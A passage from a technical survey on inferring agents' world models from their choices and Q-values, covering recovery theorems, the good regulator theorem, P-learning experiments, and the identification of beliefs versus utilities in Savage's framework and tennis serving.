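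Asking the same agents deeper questions reduced the error at first, but then made little difference. For agents with 5,000 steps of experience, the error fell from 0.082 at depth 10 to 0.046 at depth 100, but only to 0.044 at depth 600. The remaining error presumably comes from errors in the agents' own models, which the bets can only reproduce. These agents were designed to plan with an explicit model, so the experiment shows that the method can extract a model from choices, but not that agents trained without one would acquire one.

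Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the idea of a uniform failure rate. They consider deterministic agents that base each action only on the current state and the goal. They prove that if such an agent is not optimal, it will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that is 99% as likely as the best policy to complete one sub-goal is only about 5% as likely to complete 300 in a row. The recovery theorem still holds, because it applies at a fixed depth, but we cannot expect to get arbitrarily accurate models by asking about ever deeper goals, since few agents stay competent at every depth.

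Lu and colleagues also show why the policy alone is not enough to recover the world model. For any agent that does badly on a set of goals, they can construct a different world model in which the same behaviour is competent. An observer who assumes competence could then recover the wrong model, so competence has to be established in some other way.

Their alternative is to check one transition at a time. The agent bets on exactly r successes or exactly r + 1, and the tester certifies a transition if the agent's choices are consistent with its true probability. For certified transitions and δ below one half, the error is at most

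1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

At n = 100, Lu and colleagues report a bound of 0.67 percentage points, against 5.31 for the earlier theorem. Part of this gap seems to arise because n is the number of attempts in their procedure but the number of sub-goals, about two per attempt, in the earlier bound. Their bound is better only when δ is small, because its last term does not shrink with more attempts. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, this term stays at 0.07. Exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes are almost equally likely near the peak of the distribution, so a slightly careless agent can confuse them over a wide range of r.

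The tester must already know the true probabilities, for example from a simulator, so the procedure can show where an agent's implied model is accurate but cannot discover unknown dynamics. In a maze with 625 cells, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent reliably fetched the key and unlocked the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops.

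### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the original theorem's assumptions that the policy is deterministic and that the agent sees the state.

If the agent chooses at random, the observer looks for the k at which it starts to favour the other bet. This works only if δ is below one half. The two bets' chances of winning add up to 1, so an agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin wins half the time. Even the best bet can't win more than every time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate is at most one half, even though it uses no information about the door.

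With a lower failure rate, the agent must favour the better bet once that bet's chance of winning exceeds 1/2 + δ/(2(1 − δ)), which is 62.5% for δ = 0.2. With 20 attempts and p = 0.3, neither bet reaches 62.5% at k = 5 or k = 6, so the switch can occur at 5, 6 or 7. A deterministic agent with the same failure rate must switch at 6. The error of Cifuentes's estimate still falls as one over the square root of the number of attempts, but the guarantee is weaker. For p = 0.3 and 50 attempts, the bound is 0.106 instead of 0.065 at δ = 0, and 0.167 instead of 0.084 at δ = 0.4. These bounds also assume that the observer knows the agent's choice probabilities exactly.

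The same result holds when the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state, even if all states look alike. The agent needs knowledge only to choose the better bet, because winning it requires no navigation. A robot that moves at random will keep returning to the hall and trying the door, and each attempt works with probability p whether or not the robot knows where it is.

In this case, the observer recovers the transition function between the true, hidden states. The observer cannot learn from the bets how observations depend on the state, or what the agent believes about where it is. The bets also have to refer to the true states, so the agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals refer to observations instead, the result can fail completely. For example, when all states look alike, the best policy for such goals is the same under every transition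 function, so the observer learns nothing about the dynamics from it. Which transitions an observer could recover in less extreme cases is an open question. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking time, because moving at random is slow.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The goal "at most 6 successes in 20 attempts" has a separate alternative for each qualifying order of successes and failures, and together with the opposing bet this makes 2²⁰ sequences, or more than a million. The simpler goals need only two sequences, which are r successes in a row, with probability pʳ, or s failures in a row, with probability (1 − p)ˢ.

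For p = 0.3, the chance of 20 failures in a row is 0.080%, compared with 0.243% for five successes in a row and 0.073% for six. An optimal robot would therefore rather bet on five successes than on 20 failures, but would rather bet on 20 failures than on six successes. From these two choices, the observer can conclude that p is between 0.276 and 0.302. Richens and colleagues used similar bets in their experiment. Cifuentes proves that for deterministic agents with δ below one half, the error falls as log(n)/n, where n is proportional to the depth.

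Such bets almost always lose, but the failure rate is measured relative to the best possible chance of winning, so a competent agent must still choose correctly between them. This makes competence hard to verify, because a tester who only counted wins would need thousands of runs to notice that an agent had picked 20 failures over five successes.

### Does the agent use the model?

The theorem shows that the policy determines a model, but not that the agent uses one. An engineer could work out the best answer to every bet and store the answers in a table. We could infer p = 0.3 from a robot that only looked up these answers as clearly as from one that calculated them, even though the first robot would do no planning. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it, and they make no claim about what the agent knows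 in a deeper sense.

The result still matters, because the engineer had to know how the door behaves to fill in the table. No method of training or design can produce such a policy without that information about the environment. The theorem therefore applies to "model-free" learning, in which an agent learns from rewards without building an explicit model. If such an agent becomes competent at a wide enough range of long tasks, its policy must still contain the environment's dynamics.

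An agent can also know more than its choices reveal. If it has an accurate model but plans badly, the model inferred from its bets can be wrong. Researchers may still find the knowledge by studying a neural network's internal activations. Inference from bets doesn't require access to the network's internals, however. It also recovers transition probabilities, whereas much of the work on activations looks for representations of the current state.

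A variant of the theorem uses the same bets to recover the transition probabilities that the agent believes. It defines competence by the agent's model instead of the true environment, so every choice must come within δ of the best according to that model. The variant allows for poor planning, but it assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it fairly consistently, so it can't be evidence that a model exists. These assumptions are still weaker than the axioms of Savage's theorem on inferring beliefs and preferences, which require a full ranking of the available actions.

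The pessimistic robot believes that the door works half as often as it does, so when the true p is 0.3, it believes 0.15 and switches at k = 3 in 20 attempts. An observer who assumes that the robot acts on its own beliefs will correctly infer a belief of 0.15, but one who assumes that it is competent in the real world will take 0.15 as an estimate of the door's true reliability. The bet on at most three successes is actually only 12% as likely to win as its rival, so the robot's failure rate is 0.88, and the theorem allows an error of up to 0.30. The robot's answers don't indicate which interpretation is right. In bets on 1,000 attempts, the same false belief would lead the robot to accept bets that it has practically no chance of winning, so evidence that it does well in long tasks would rule the belief out.

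Both versions assume a known list of states. The observer writes the goals in terms of these states, and the agent has to understand them the same way. If the robot's model has a single state for the hall and the kitchen, bets about moving from one to the other have no clear meaning for the robot. The procedure fills in the probabilities of a model whose states the observer has already chosen. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, raises the same problem by asking whose variables the recovered model uses, and whether two models that make the same predictions must be translatable into each other.

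### The good regulator theorem

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a system with several possible states, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. They call the regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, making the outcome as predictable as possible.

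The proof shows that an optimal regulator cannot respond to the same state in ways that lead to different outcomes, because it could then lower the entropy by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. All its responses to a given state therefore lead to the same outcome, so it needs only one of them. The simplest optimal regulator's response is then a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

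Almost anything counts as a model in this sense. Suppose the system's state is whether the robot's door would open if the robot tried it, and the outcome is where the robot ends up. A robot that always goes to the charger makes the outcome certain, so it is an optimal regulator. Its response is a constant function of the door's state, which qualifies as a model even though the door's state makes no difference to what the robot does. The robot would still be an optimal regulator if it wanted to be in the kitchen, because low entropy only means that the outcome is predictable. In an online discussion of the theorem, one reader made the same point with a regulator that does nothing and lets the streets fill with rubbish.

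Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, notes that the proof also lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so the regulator doesn't have to infer it. He proposes a version in which the regulator first receives some data and must decide what to remember. It later learns which of many tasks it faces, and must perform that task using only its memory and the new information. The regulator's memory must be equivalent to the Bayesian posterior over the system's state if it performs optimally, stores as little as possible, and faces tasks varied enough that any difference in what the data imply about the state matters for at least one task.

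For example, suppose a robot watches 100 attempts at the door before it learns which bet it will face. If the possible bets are varied enough, it has to remember the number of successes but not their order. As in the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the variety of tasks forces the agent to have information about its environment. Wentworth's result also describes what the agent stores, which the recovery theorem does not, but it assumes that the agent decides perfectly and stores no more information than it needs.

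*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) requires a regulator only to keep itself and its environment within an acceptable set of states, given a suitable start. It proves that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its sensors. These beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation, and another observer might attribute different ones. The attributed model can also be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues account for simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent model. Their theorem covers far more agents than the recovery theorem, but it implies much less about what they have learned.

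### Adapting to changed environments

A thermostat keeps a room warm as long as its output controls a heater. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead, it will cool the room further whenever the temperature drops. Levine uses this example to introduce a 2024 theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that keep succeeding after such changes.

A causal network represents the environment. Each variable depends on its direct causes through a local mechanism. An experimenter can intervene on a variable, for example by fixing its value, and can hide some variables from the agent. The agent knows which intervention is in force and responds with a policy. The observer knows the agent's utility function. If the agent's expected utility is within δ of the best possible after every such intervention, its policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects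 its utility. The error is zero at δ = 0 and grows in proportion to δ for small δ. The theorem holds for almost all networks of the kind it covers, with exceptions such as exact ties.

The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose treatment A can cure only patients with a hidden condition, and treatment B only patients without it. The experimenter gives patients the condition with probability α and tells the agent α. Suppose B cures 60% of the patients it can help, and the agent switches from B to A at α = 0.4. The two treatments must cure equal shares of all patients at that point, so 0.4q = 0.6 × 0.6, where q is A's cure rate among the patients it can help. This gives q = 90%. Mixing other pairs of interventions in the same way reveals the other probabilities and shows which variables directly affect which.

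As in the previous section, the experimenter changes the environment, but here the observer knows the goal and infers how the environment works. Varying the environment reveals more about how it works than varying the goal does. Richens and colleagues explain that an agent that knows the transition function can be optimal for every goal in a fixed environment, but the transition function usually does not determine which of two simultaneous changes causes the other.

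Adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose the kitchen light and a heater always come on together. To plan for any goal in the building as it is, the robot needs to know only how likely each action is to turn both on, not whether the light triggers the heater or the heater triggers the light. But if someone disconnects the light, a robot whose goal is a warm kitchen has to know which one triggers the other to predict whether the heater will still come on.

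The causal theorem is also narrower because it assumes that the agent's decision affects utility directly, without changing the environmental variables that also affect utility. The agent therefore never has to plan through a chain of consequences. The recovery procedure needs unlimited, exact answers from the agent. One open problem Levine lists is how many experiments the procedure would need if each answer were a single action sampled from the agent's policy.

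## World models recovered from value functions

An observer who can read an agent's Q-values, for example from a neural network that computes them, can infer much more than one who sees only its choices. With x = 3, y = 1 and γ = 0.9, the robot's choice of a showed only that p is at least 0.208. An observer who knows the rewards and the layout of the building, and also sees that the Q-value of a is 10.34, can infer that the door works exactly half the time, because no other p gives that value.

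Even so, different world models can have the same Q-values. Suppose an agent in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit. It stands at a fork where the left and right turns lead to two different squares, each five steps from the exit. With γ = 0.9, both squares have a value of 0.66 and both turns have a Q-value of 0.59. These numbers would stay the same if the two turns swapped destinations, so it is impossible to infer from them which turn leads to which square.

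### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat this ambiguity as an advantage. An agent that plans with a learned model needs one that gives the right values, and a wrong model that does so may be simpler than the true one. They choose a set of policies and a set of functions that assign a number to each state. Two models are value equivalent if looking one step ahead gives the same result in both for every policy and function in these sets. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that a value-equivalent model can leave out features of the environment that don't matter for the task.

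Adding policies or functions can only shrink the class of equivalent models. If the rewards are known, the class for an environment with n states and k actions has dimension at most n(nk − mj), where m is the number of independent policies and j the number of independent functions. For the robot, this bound is 3(6 − mj), which reaches zero with two policies and three functions, leaving only the true model. Grimm and colleagues wanted a large class so that an agent could pick a simple model from it, but an observer who wants to know how the environment works needs the class to shrink to one member.

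### The Bellman equation as a linear system

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* shrinks the class by using Q-values for several goals. Each goal g is a reward function r_g that depends on the state the agent arrives in. The total worth of arriving in state s' is

M_g(s') = r_g(s') + γV_g(s'),

and the Bellman equation becomes

Q_g(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) M_g(s').

The observer knows the rewards, the discount factor, the policy and the Q-values. Averaging the Q-values over the policy's actions gives V_g, so the observer can calculate every M_g(s'). Only the transition probabilities are unknown. For each state and action, the equations for all the goals form a linear system,

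M·P(s,a) = Q(s,a),

where the matrix M has one row per goal and one column per state. If M has full rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others, the solution is unique.

Suppose the robot always takes b, but has Q-values for three goals, which give a reward of 1 for arriving in the hall, in the kitchen and at the charger. For p = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the numbers for taking a in the hall are:

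| Goal | M(H) | M(K) | M(C) | Q(H,a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 5.263 | 4.737 | 4.737 | 5.000 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Charger | 4.737 | 4.263 | 5.263 | 4.500 |

The kitchen row shows that a leads to the kitchen with probability 0.5. Putting this into the other two rows leaves

5.263 P(H) + 4.737 P(C) = 2.632

4.737 P(H) + 5.263 P(C) = 2.368.

Adding these equations gives P(H) + P(C) = 0.5, and subtracting them gives P(H) − P(C) = 0.5. Action a therefore leaves the robot in the hall half the time and never takes it to the charger. The observer has learned how well the door works even though the robot never tries it. The robot must have learned the value of a in some other way, such as by exploring during training.

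With less varied goals, the same method fails. Suppose the goals reward arriving in the hall, arriving at either the kitchen or the charger, and arriving anywhere:

| Goal | M(H) | M(K) | M(C) | Q(H,a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 5.263 | 4.737 | 4.737 | 5.000 |
| Kitchen or charger | 4.737 | 5.263 | 5.263 | 5.000 |
| Anywhere | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The last row is the sum of the other two, and the columns for the kitchen and the charger are identical, so the rank is 2. From the equations, we can tell that action a leaves the robot in the hall half the time, but not where it goes the rest of the time. The kitchen and the charger are like the two squares in the maze.

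### How many goals are enough

In a finite deterministic environment, the Q-values for one goal are usually enough to recover the world model. Each action leads to a single next state s', so Q(s,a) equals M(s'), and the observer can identify s' by finding the state with that value of M. For example, with a perfect door, x = 3 and y = 1, M is 14.21 for the hall, 15.79 for the kitchen and 13.79 for the charger. The Q-value of action a in the hall is 15.79, so a leads to the kitchen.

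The lookup works if no two states share the same M. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* proves that this is true for almost every reward function, meaning that rewards drawn at random from a continuous distribution fail this condition with probability zero. But people don't choose rewards at random, and in a maze that rewards only the exit, some states will often share the same M. Adding a small random number to each state's reward breaks these ties.

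Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, had already used this lookup for rewards that depend on the current state and action. With such rewards, the observer can identify the next state only by its value, so it cannot tell the kitchen from the charger, which have the same value because both lead straight back to the hall. Adamczyk suggests comparing value functions for several policies or tasks, since each can rule out some candidate states. The lookup also tolerates errors that are small compared with the gaps between states. In the perfect-door example, the smallest gap is 0.42, and errors of up to 0.11 in the Q-values cannot change the answer.

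If transitions are random, as many goals as states are enough for almost every set of rewards. If each goal is to reach a particular state, as is common in practice, M can lose full rank only for exceptional policies or discount factors. In one example with three states, this happens only at the discount factor γ = 1/√2. Even then, only one solution has probabilities that sum to one. In general, requiring probabilities to sum to one adds an equation and reduces the number of goals needed by one. For the robot, two goals give 12 Q-values for the 12 unknowns in its transition function.

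Fewer goals are enough when each action has few possible outcomes. If an action can lead to at most N states and the observer knows which ones, N − 1 goals suffice. An observer who knows that a leads to either the kitchen or the hall needs only one. With x = 3 and y = 1, the equation is 11.38p + 9.31(1 − p) = 10.34, so p = 0.5. If the observer didn't know the possible outcomes, the same Q-value would also fit an action that leads to the kitchen 48.3% of the time and to the charger otherwise. An observer who knows N but not which states are possible needs up to 2N − 1 goals, because two candidate distributions can together cover 2N different states.

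With a single goal, observing more policies and discount factors may not help identify the world model. Suppose an action leads from a hall to one of three rooms, which give rewards of 1, 2 and 3 at every step and which the agent can never leave. The action might always lead to the second room, or lead to the first and third with equal probability. Its Q-value is 2/(1 − γ) in both cases, whatever the policy and the discount factor. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* proves that no single reward function can distinguish all environments of this type when there are four or more states. Adding a second goal that gives a reward of 1 only in the second room would distinguish the two cases here, since the action's Q-value for that goal would be 1/(1 − γ) in the first case and zero in the second.

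When the state is continuous, a single value function rarely distinguishes all states. Adamczyk's guarantee for this case requires the values of any two states to differ by at least a fixed L times the distance between them. In two or more dimensions, no bounded value function meets this requirement. A grid of N² points spaced 1/N apart in a unit square would need N² values at least L/N apart, so their range would grow without limit as N increases.

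For a deterministic environment with d state variables, almost any 2d + 1 goals with bell-shaped rewards determine the dynamics, provided the agent follows the same policy for all of them and the value functions are very smooth. Two states have 2d coordinates between them, and each goal under which they have equal value imposes one equation on those coordinates. With 2d + 1 goals there are more equations than unknowns, so typically no two distinct states have equal value under every goal. If the reward is instead 1 within a fixed distance of a target and 0 elsewhere, the proof requires infinitely many targets, covering the whole state space and its surroundings. For random dynamics in continuous spaces, the existing proofs cover only agents that follow the same policy for every goal.

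### Errors in the Q-values

Real agents have only approximate Q-values. Suppose each goal is to reach one of the states and the agent follows the same policy for every goal, as in the first table. If the errors in the Q-values for each state and action add up to at most ε over all goals, the errors in the recovered probabilities add up to at most 4ε/(1 − 2ε). For ε = 0.05, this bound is about 0.22. When the agent has a different policy for each goal, the bound also depends on how close M is to losing full rank.

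This bound does not grow as γ approaches 1, but the Q-values do. At γ = 0.99, the entries 5.263 and 4.737 in the first table become 50.25 and 49.75. The gap between them is still about 0.5, so the relative error in the Q-values has to be about a tenth as large to give an equally good model.

### P-learning

Standard Q-learning adjusts the Q-values until the two sides of the Bellman equation agree on transitions from the environment. P-learning, the extraction method in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts the transition probabilities instead. For each state and action, it starts from a guess P and repeats the update

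P ← P − αMᵀ(MP − Q).

MP − Q is the mismatch for each goal, and the update changes P in the direction that reduces the squared mismatch fastest. If the step size α is small enough, P converges to the solution nearest the initial guess. The guess affects the result only when there is more than one solution. It then determines which one the update finds, just as the starting point of gradient ascent can determine which compatible reward an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm finds.

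With the less varied goals in the second table, an initial guess of one third for each room leads to 50% for the hall and 25% each for the kitchen and the charger. If the initial guess is that action a always leads to the charger, the result is 50% for the hall, 75% for the charger and −25% for the kitchen. These values solve the equations, but a probability can't be negative. Projecting P onto valid probabilities after every step prevents such results, as does representing P with a neural network whose outputs are always valid probabilities.

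For large or continuous state spaces, P-learning trains a neural network on random combinations of state, action and goal. The network generates any next states needed for training, so the method requires no further interaction with the environment. In a deterministic environment, the network predicts a single next state and learns to make the value of reaching it match the agent's Q-value.

### Experiments with trained agents

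The researchers first tested extraction in FourRooms, a grid of 68 cells divided into four rooms. They trained agents on some goals, extracted a world model from each agent's Q-values, and used it to plan for two new goals. These required reaching a cell without entering certain unsafe cells, a restriction absent from training. Because the grid is small, the researchers solved the equations directly.

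| Version of FourRooms | Training goals | Return on the new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Moves always succeed | 1 | Optimal |
| Wind turns half the moves by 90° | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Four cells teleport the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The single goal in the first version had random noise in its rewards to break ties. In the windy version, the researchers limited the solver to five possible outcomes, the current cell and its four neighbours, so four goals match the theory. In the teleporting version, 20 goals are far fewer than the 68 that the theorem requires. Two likely reasons are that most moves there still have a single outcome and that the solver ruled out negative probabilities, a constraint the theorem doesn't use. A plan can also be nearly optimal despite errors in parts of the model that it doesn't rely on.

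Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. The researchers trained agents to bring its fingertip to four positions, rewarding them only when it came close enough to the target. The Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. This is possible because P-learning uses the Bellman equation from one step to the next, which Q-values can nearly satisfy even when they are far from correct. The model's design may also have helped. It predicts a change to the current state and starts out predicting almost none, which is already a good guess if the arm moves little in one step.

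Planning for new goals is a harder test, because a model in which nothing moves would fail it. The researchers trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies were nearly optimal at reaching a position twice as far out as any training goal, at reaching a given pair of joint angles, and at reaching a given pair of joint velocities. None of the training goals included velocity, but the arm's velocity affects how soon it reaches a position, so Q-values for positions contain information about velocity.

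The researchers also compared 42 network sizes in Reacher, training ten agents of each size. The rank correlation between an agent's return and the error of its extracted model was −0.98, so agents with higher returns almost always had more accurate models. A network with more capacity might improve both return and model accuracy, so this correlation doesn't show that an accurate model makes an agent perform better.

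In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. A model extracted from an agent trained on four position goals had a normalised error of 6.7 × 10⁻³, which was accurate enough to plan for new goals such as reaching a given speed, or reaching the top without going too fast. The researchers also trained a second agent on four velocity goals. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The researchers suggest that agents trained on goals about a few variables tend to learn how all the relevant variables behave. The result also shows that two models can agree because they share the same errors.

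### What the method requires

P-learning needs the agent's Q-values, policy and discount factor, and the reward function for each goal. Many agents have no Q-values to read. The theory also assumes the agent can see the full state, and the researchers have not tested the method on very large finite environments. If the environment is still available, learning a model from recorded transitions is usually more efficient.

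Suggestive evidence comes from a more complex game, Crafter, which is a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) edited the game state and checked how an agent's estimate of its value changed. An agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond, and in 95.6% of tests the estimate was highest when both the diamond and the pickaxe were present. In 99.3% of tests, the estimate was higher for a ripe plant than for an unripe one, which the agent cannot eat.

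These values reflect some of the game's rules, but they do not determine a transition function. The agent had only one reward function, and its network estimated state values, not action values. The agent might also have learned that a diamond and a pickaxe together usually precede a reward, without representing the steps in between.

A unique model can still be wrong. When there are as many goals as states, the equations have exactly one solution for almost any numbers put in place of the Q-values, even random ones. Negative probabilities in the solution, or probabilities that don't sum to one, are then a warning sign. Using more goals than states adds a further check, because the equations then usually have no solution unless the Q-values are consistent with some world model.

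These checks can miss a mistake about the goal. Suppose the observer knows that action a leads to either the kitchen or the hall, but believes that arriving at the kitchen gives a reward of 4 when it really gives 3. The Q-value of 10.34 then implies that the door works 34% of the time instead of the true 50%. This is a valid probability and fits the robot's Q-values exactly.

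## When the agent's goal and beliefs are both unknown

An observer who was wrong about the kitchen's reward also inferred the wrong reliability for the door, and the robot's Q-values did not reveal the mistake. The problem is worse for an observer who knows neither the robot's rewards nor its beliefs, because a stronger desire can make up for lower confidence. Let p now be the probability with which the robot believes the door will open. If a hard-optimal robot with γ = 0.9 always chooses a, its behaviour fits every pair of p and x/y that satisfies the same inequality as before:

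x/y ≥ (1 + 0.9p) / (1.9p).

The robot may be certain the door will open and only slightly prefer the kitchen to the charger, or it may expect the door to open one time in ten and want the kitchen six times as much.

Soft-optimal behaviour narrows this region to a curve if the observer knows λ and y. With λ = 1 and y = 1, all of these robots choose a on 57.7% of their visits to the hall:

| Believed p | Kitchen's reward x | Rate of a now | Rate of a once the robot learns that the door always opens |
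|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.52 | 57.7% | 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 3.38 | 57.7% | 91.5% |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 57.7% | 73.1% |
| 1.00 | 1.31 | 57.7% | 57.7% |

The observer could try to separate the two unknowns by offering a bet. Suppose the robot learns that arriving at the kitchen now earns an extra reward of 1. The more it trusts the door, the more its rate of choosing a should rise. With p = 0.5 the rate rises to 72.4%, and with p = 1 it rises to 78.8%. But inferring p from this rate assumes that the bonus is worth exactly 1 to the robot when it is in the kitchen. If the bonus were worth 1.53 there, the robot with p = 0.5 would also choose a 78.8% of the time. Decision theorists have debated this assumption for more than sixty years.

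### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) proves the classical claim that choices reveal both beliefs and desires. In Savage's theory, a state is a way that the uncertain facts might turn out, such as rain or no rain. An act assigns a consequence to every state, for example "win 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise". The theorem assumes that a person's ranking of all possible acts satisfies several axioms. One, the sure-thing principle, requires that the ranking of two acts not depend on states in which both have the same consequence. Another requires that a person who prefers one consequence to another do so in every state.

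If the axioms hold, the person ranks acts as if by their expected utility,

Σ P(s) u(f(s)),

where f(s) is the consequence of act f in state s. Exactly one probability P fits the ranking, and the utility u is unique up to its zero point and unit. The probabilities come from comparing bets with the same prize. Someone who likes a bet on rain exactly as much as a bet on 40 of the 100 tickets in a fair lottery gives rain a probability of 0.40.

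The uniqueness of P depends on writing utility as u(c), a function of the consequence c alone. If utility may also depend on the state, many other probabilities fit. Take any probability Q that is positive wherever P is, and define a new utility

u'(s,c) = u(c) P(s)/Q(s).

Then Q(s)u'(s,c) equals P(s)u(c) in every state, so every act has the same expected utility as before. No choice between acts can distinguish the two explanations. The axioms guarantee that an explanation with state-independent utility exists, but not that its probabilities are what the person believes.

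Suppose someone will pay up to 0.40 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. Let π be their probability of rain and w the value of money to them in rain, relative to its value in dry weather. For stakes this small, the highest price they will pay is

πw / (πw + 1 − π).

A price of 0.40 fits a belief of 0.40 if money is worth the same whether or not it rains (w = 1). It also fits a belief of 0.25 if money is worth twice as much in rain (w = 2), as it might be to a street trader who sells little on wet days, and a belief of 0.10 if money is worth six times as much in rain (w = 6).

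*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives a starker example, adapted from letters between Savage and Robert Aumann. A man is paralysed, and his wife believes he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. If it were worth twice as much, she would pay up to 0.18 for a ticket that pays 1 on his recovery. An observer who assumed state-independent utility would therefore overestimate the probability she assigns to his recovery. Savage conceded to Aumann that the problem was serious, but was willing to live with it until someone found a better approach.

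Some theorists have replied that the problem is harmless, since both explanations predict the same choices between acts. Tsakas answers that people often want to know a belief for reasons other than predicting choices. An investor may want to know what a property expert really thinks about future house prices without caring whether the expert will buy a house. The difference also matters for prediction if beliefs later change. For example, the robots in the table above will behave differently once they learn that the door works.

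### Eliciting beliefs when the stakes differ between states

Several remedies use choices that Savage's framework does not include. Jacques Drèze considered people who can influence which state occurs. In 1999, Edi Karni proposed a mechanism for eliciting beliefs, and Jean-Yves Jaffray and Karni proposed another. Both assume that utilities are bounded, and the beliefs they elicit approach the true ones as the payments grow without limit, so, as Tsakas notes, an experimenter would have to pay enormous sums or rely on hypothetical choices. None of these proposals has become standard.

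Tsakas instead keeps ordinary bets but adds a second uncertain fact, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband joins a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of receiving the drug and otherwise receives a placebo. His wife knows these odds but not which one he received. She bets on whether he received the placebo, with some bets counting only if he recovers and others only if he does not. In either case, she has no reason to care which treatment he had. Money may be worth more to her if he recovers, but this raises the value of the stake and the prize equally, so it does not affect the odds she will accept.

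Suppose she believes that he has a 10% chance of recovering with the placebo and a 40% chance with the drug. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he had the placebo is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, if he recovers, and 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, if he remains paralysed. The observer can infer these two numbers from her bets, and the only chances of recovery consistent with both are 10% and 40%. The 10% is the belief that the observer wanted, because learning that he had the placebo wouldn't change her estimate of his chance of recovery. The observer can then infer from her price of 0.18 for the ordinary ticket that money is worth twice as much to her if he recovers.

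The method requires her to believe the announced odds, update by Bayes' rule and think that the drug makes a difference. If she thought it useless, both answers would be 50% and the experimenter would learn nothing from them. She must also not care which treatment he received once his health is settled, but she would care if the drug had unpleasant side effects. Tsakas acknowledges that this assumption is as untestable as state-independent utility. The method's advantage is that the experimenter can choose a proxy to suit the case. If there is no trial, the experimenter could tell the wife that a doctor has predicted a recovery, but that there is a 50% chance that the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are pure noise. She is unlikely to care about the doctor's competence once she knows whether her husband has recovered.

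### Fixing the beliefs or the goal by assumption

Most models of sequential decisions avoid the problem by assuming one of the unknowns. Rational expectations, the assumption that the agent's beliefs are true, fixes the beliefs. Rawat and Rust note that this assumption can even make the discount factor identifiable under certain restrictions on the reward.

A model can fit the observed behavior equally well even when an assumption of this kind is false. Suppose the door opens half the time but the robot believes it opens a quarter of the time. An observer who assumes rational expectations would infer a kitchen reward of 2 from the robot's 57.7% rate of choosing a, but the true reward is 3.38. The observer would then predict a rate of 73.1% once the robot learns that someone has repaired the door, but the true rate will be 91.5%.

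The alternative is to fix the goal and infer the beliefs. A variant of Richens and colleagues' theorem recovers the agent's believed probabilities by letting the observer set the goals. Outside such experiments, the observer needs a setting where the goal is obvious, such as professional tennis.

*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), the study of servers' beliefs mentioned earlier, assigns the server a payoff of 1 for winning a service game and 0 for losing it. The server aims each serve to the receiver's left or right, or at the body. The relevant beliefs are the probability that a serve in each direction lands in and the probability of winning the rally if it does. Both can depend on the score and on the directions of the two previous first serves. The main analysis covers ten pairings of elite players on hard courts, such as Nadal serving to Djokovic.

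Anderson and colleagues first estimated the true probabilities from the outcomes of the serves. For most pairings, some directions were better than others, so the servers could have won more often by choosing differently. Against an opponent who did not adapt, the best strategy would have raised Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%.

Next, they looked for beliefs under which the servers' choices would make sense. The answer depended on how far ahead they assumed the servers plan. If they assumed that a server plans for the whole game, the inferred beliefs were usually too pessimistic. For Nadal serving to Federer, those beliefs imply that Nadal wins 64% of his service games, when he actually won 79%. If they assumed that he plans only to win the current point, the implied figure was 81%. Models in which servers look no further than the current point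 or the current serve fitted best for seven of the ten pairings, and the whole-game model fitted best for one.

Anderson and colleagues conclude from these results that elite servers lose games mainly because of mistaken beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, and that they optimize well given those beliefs. This is evidence against rational expectations even among experts with strong incentives and years of practice. But the beliefs were inferred from outcomes as well as choices. The estimation used the same 32 numbers to fit both where the servers aimed and what happened next, so the outcome data pulled the estimates towards the truth. The conclusion also depends on the assumed payoff. A server who avoided a tiring serve to save energy for the next set would seem to have mistaken beliefs about that serve.

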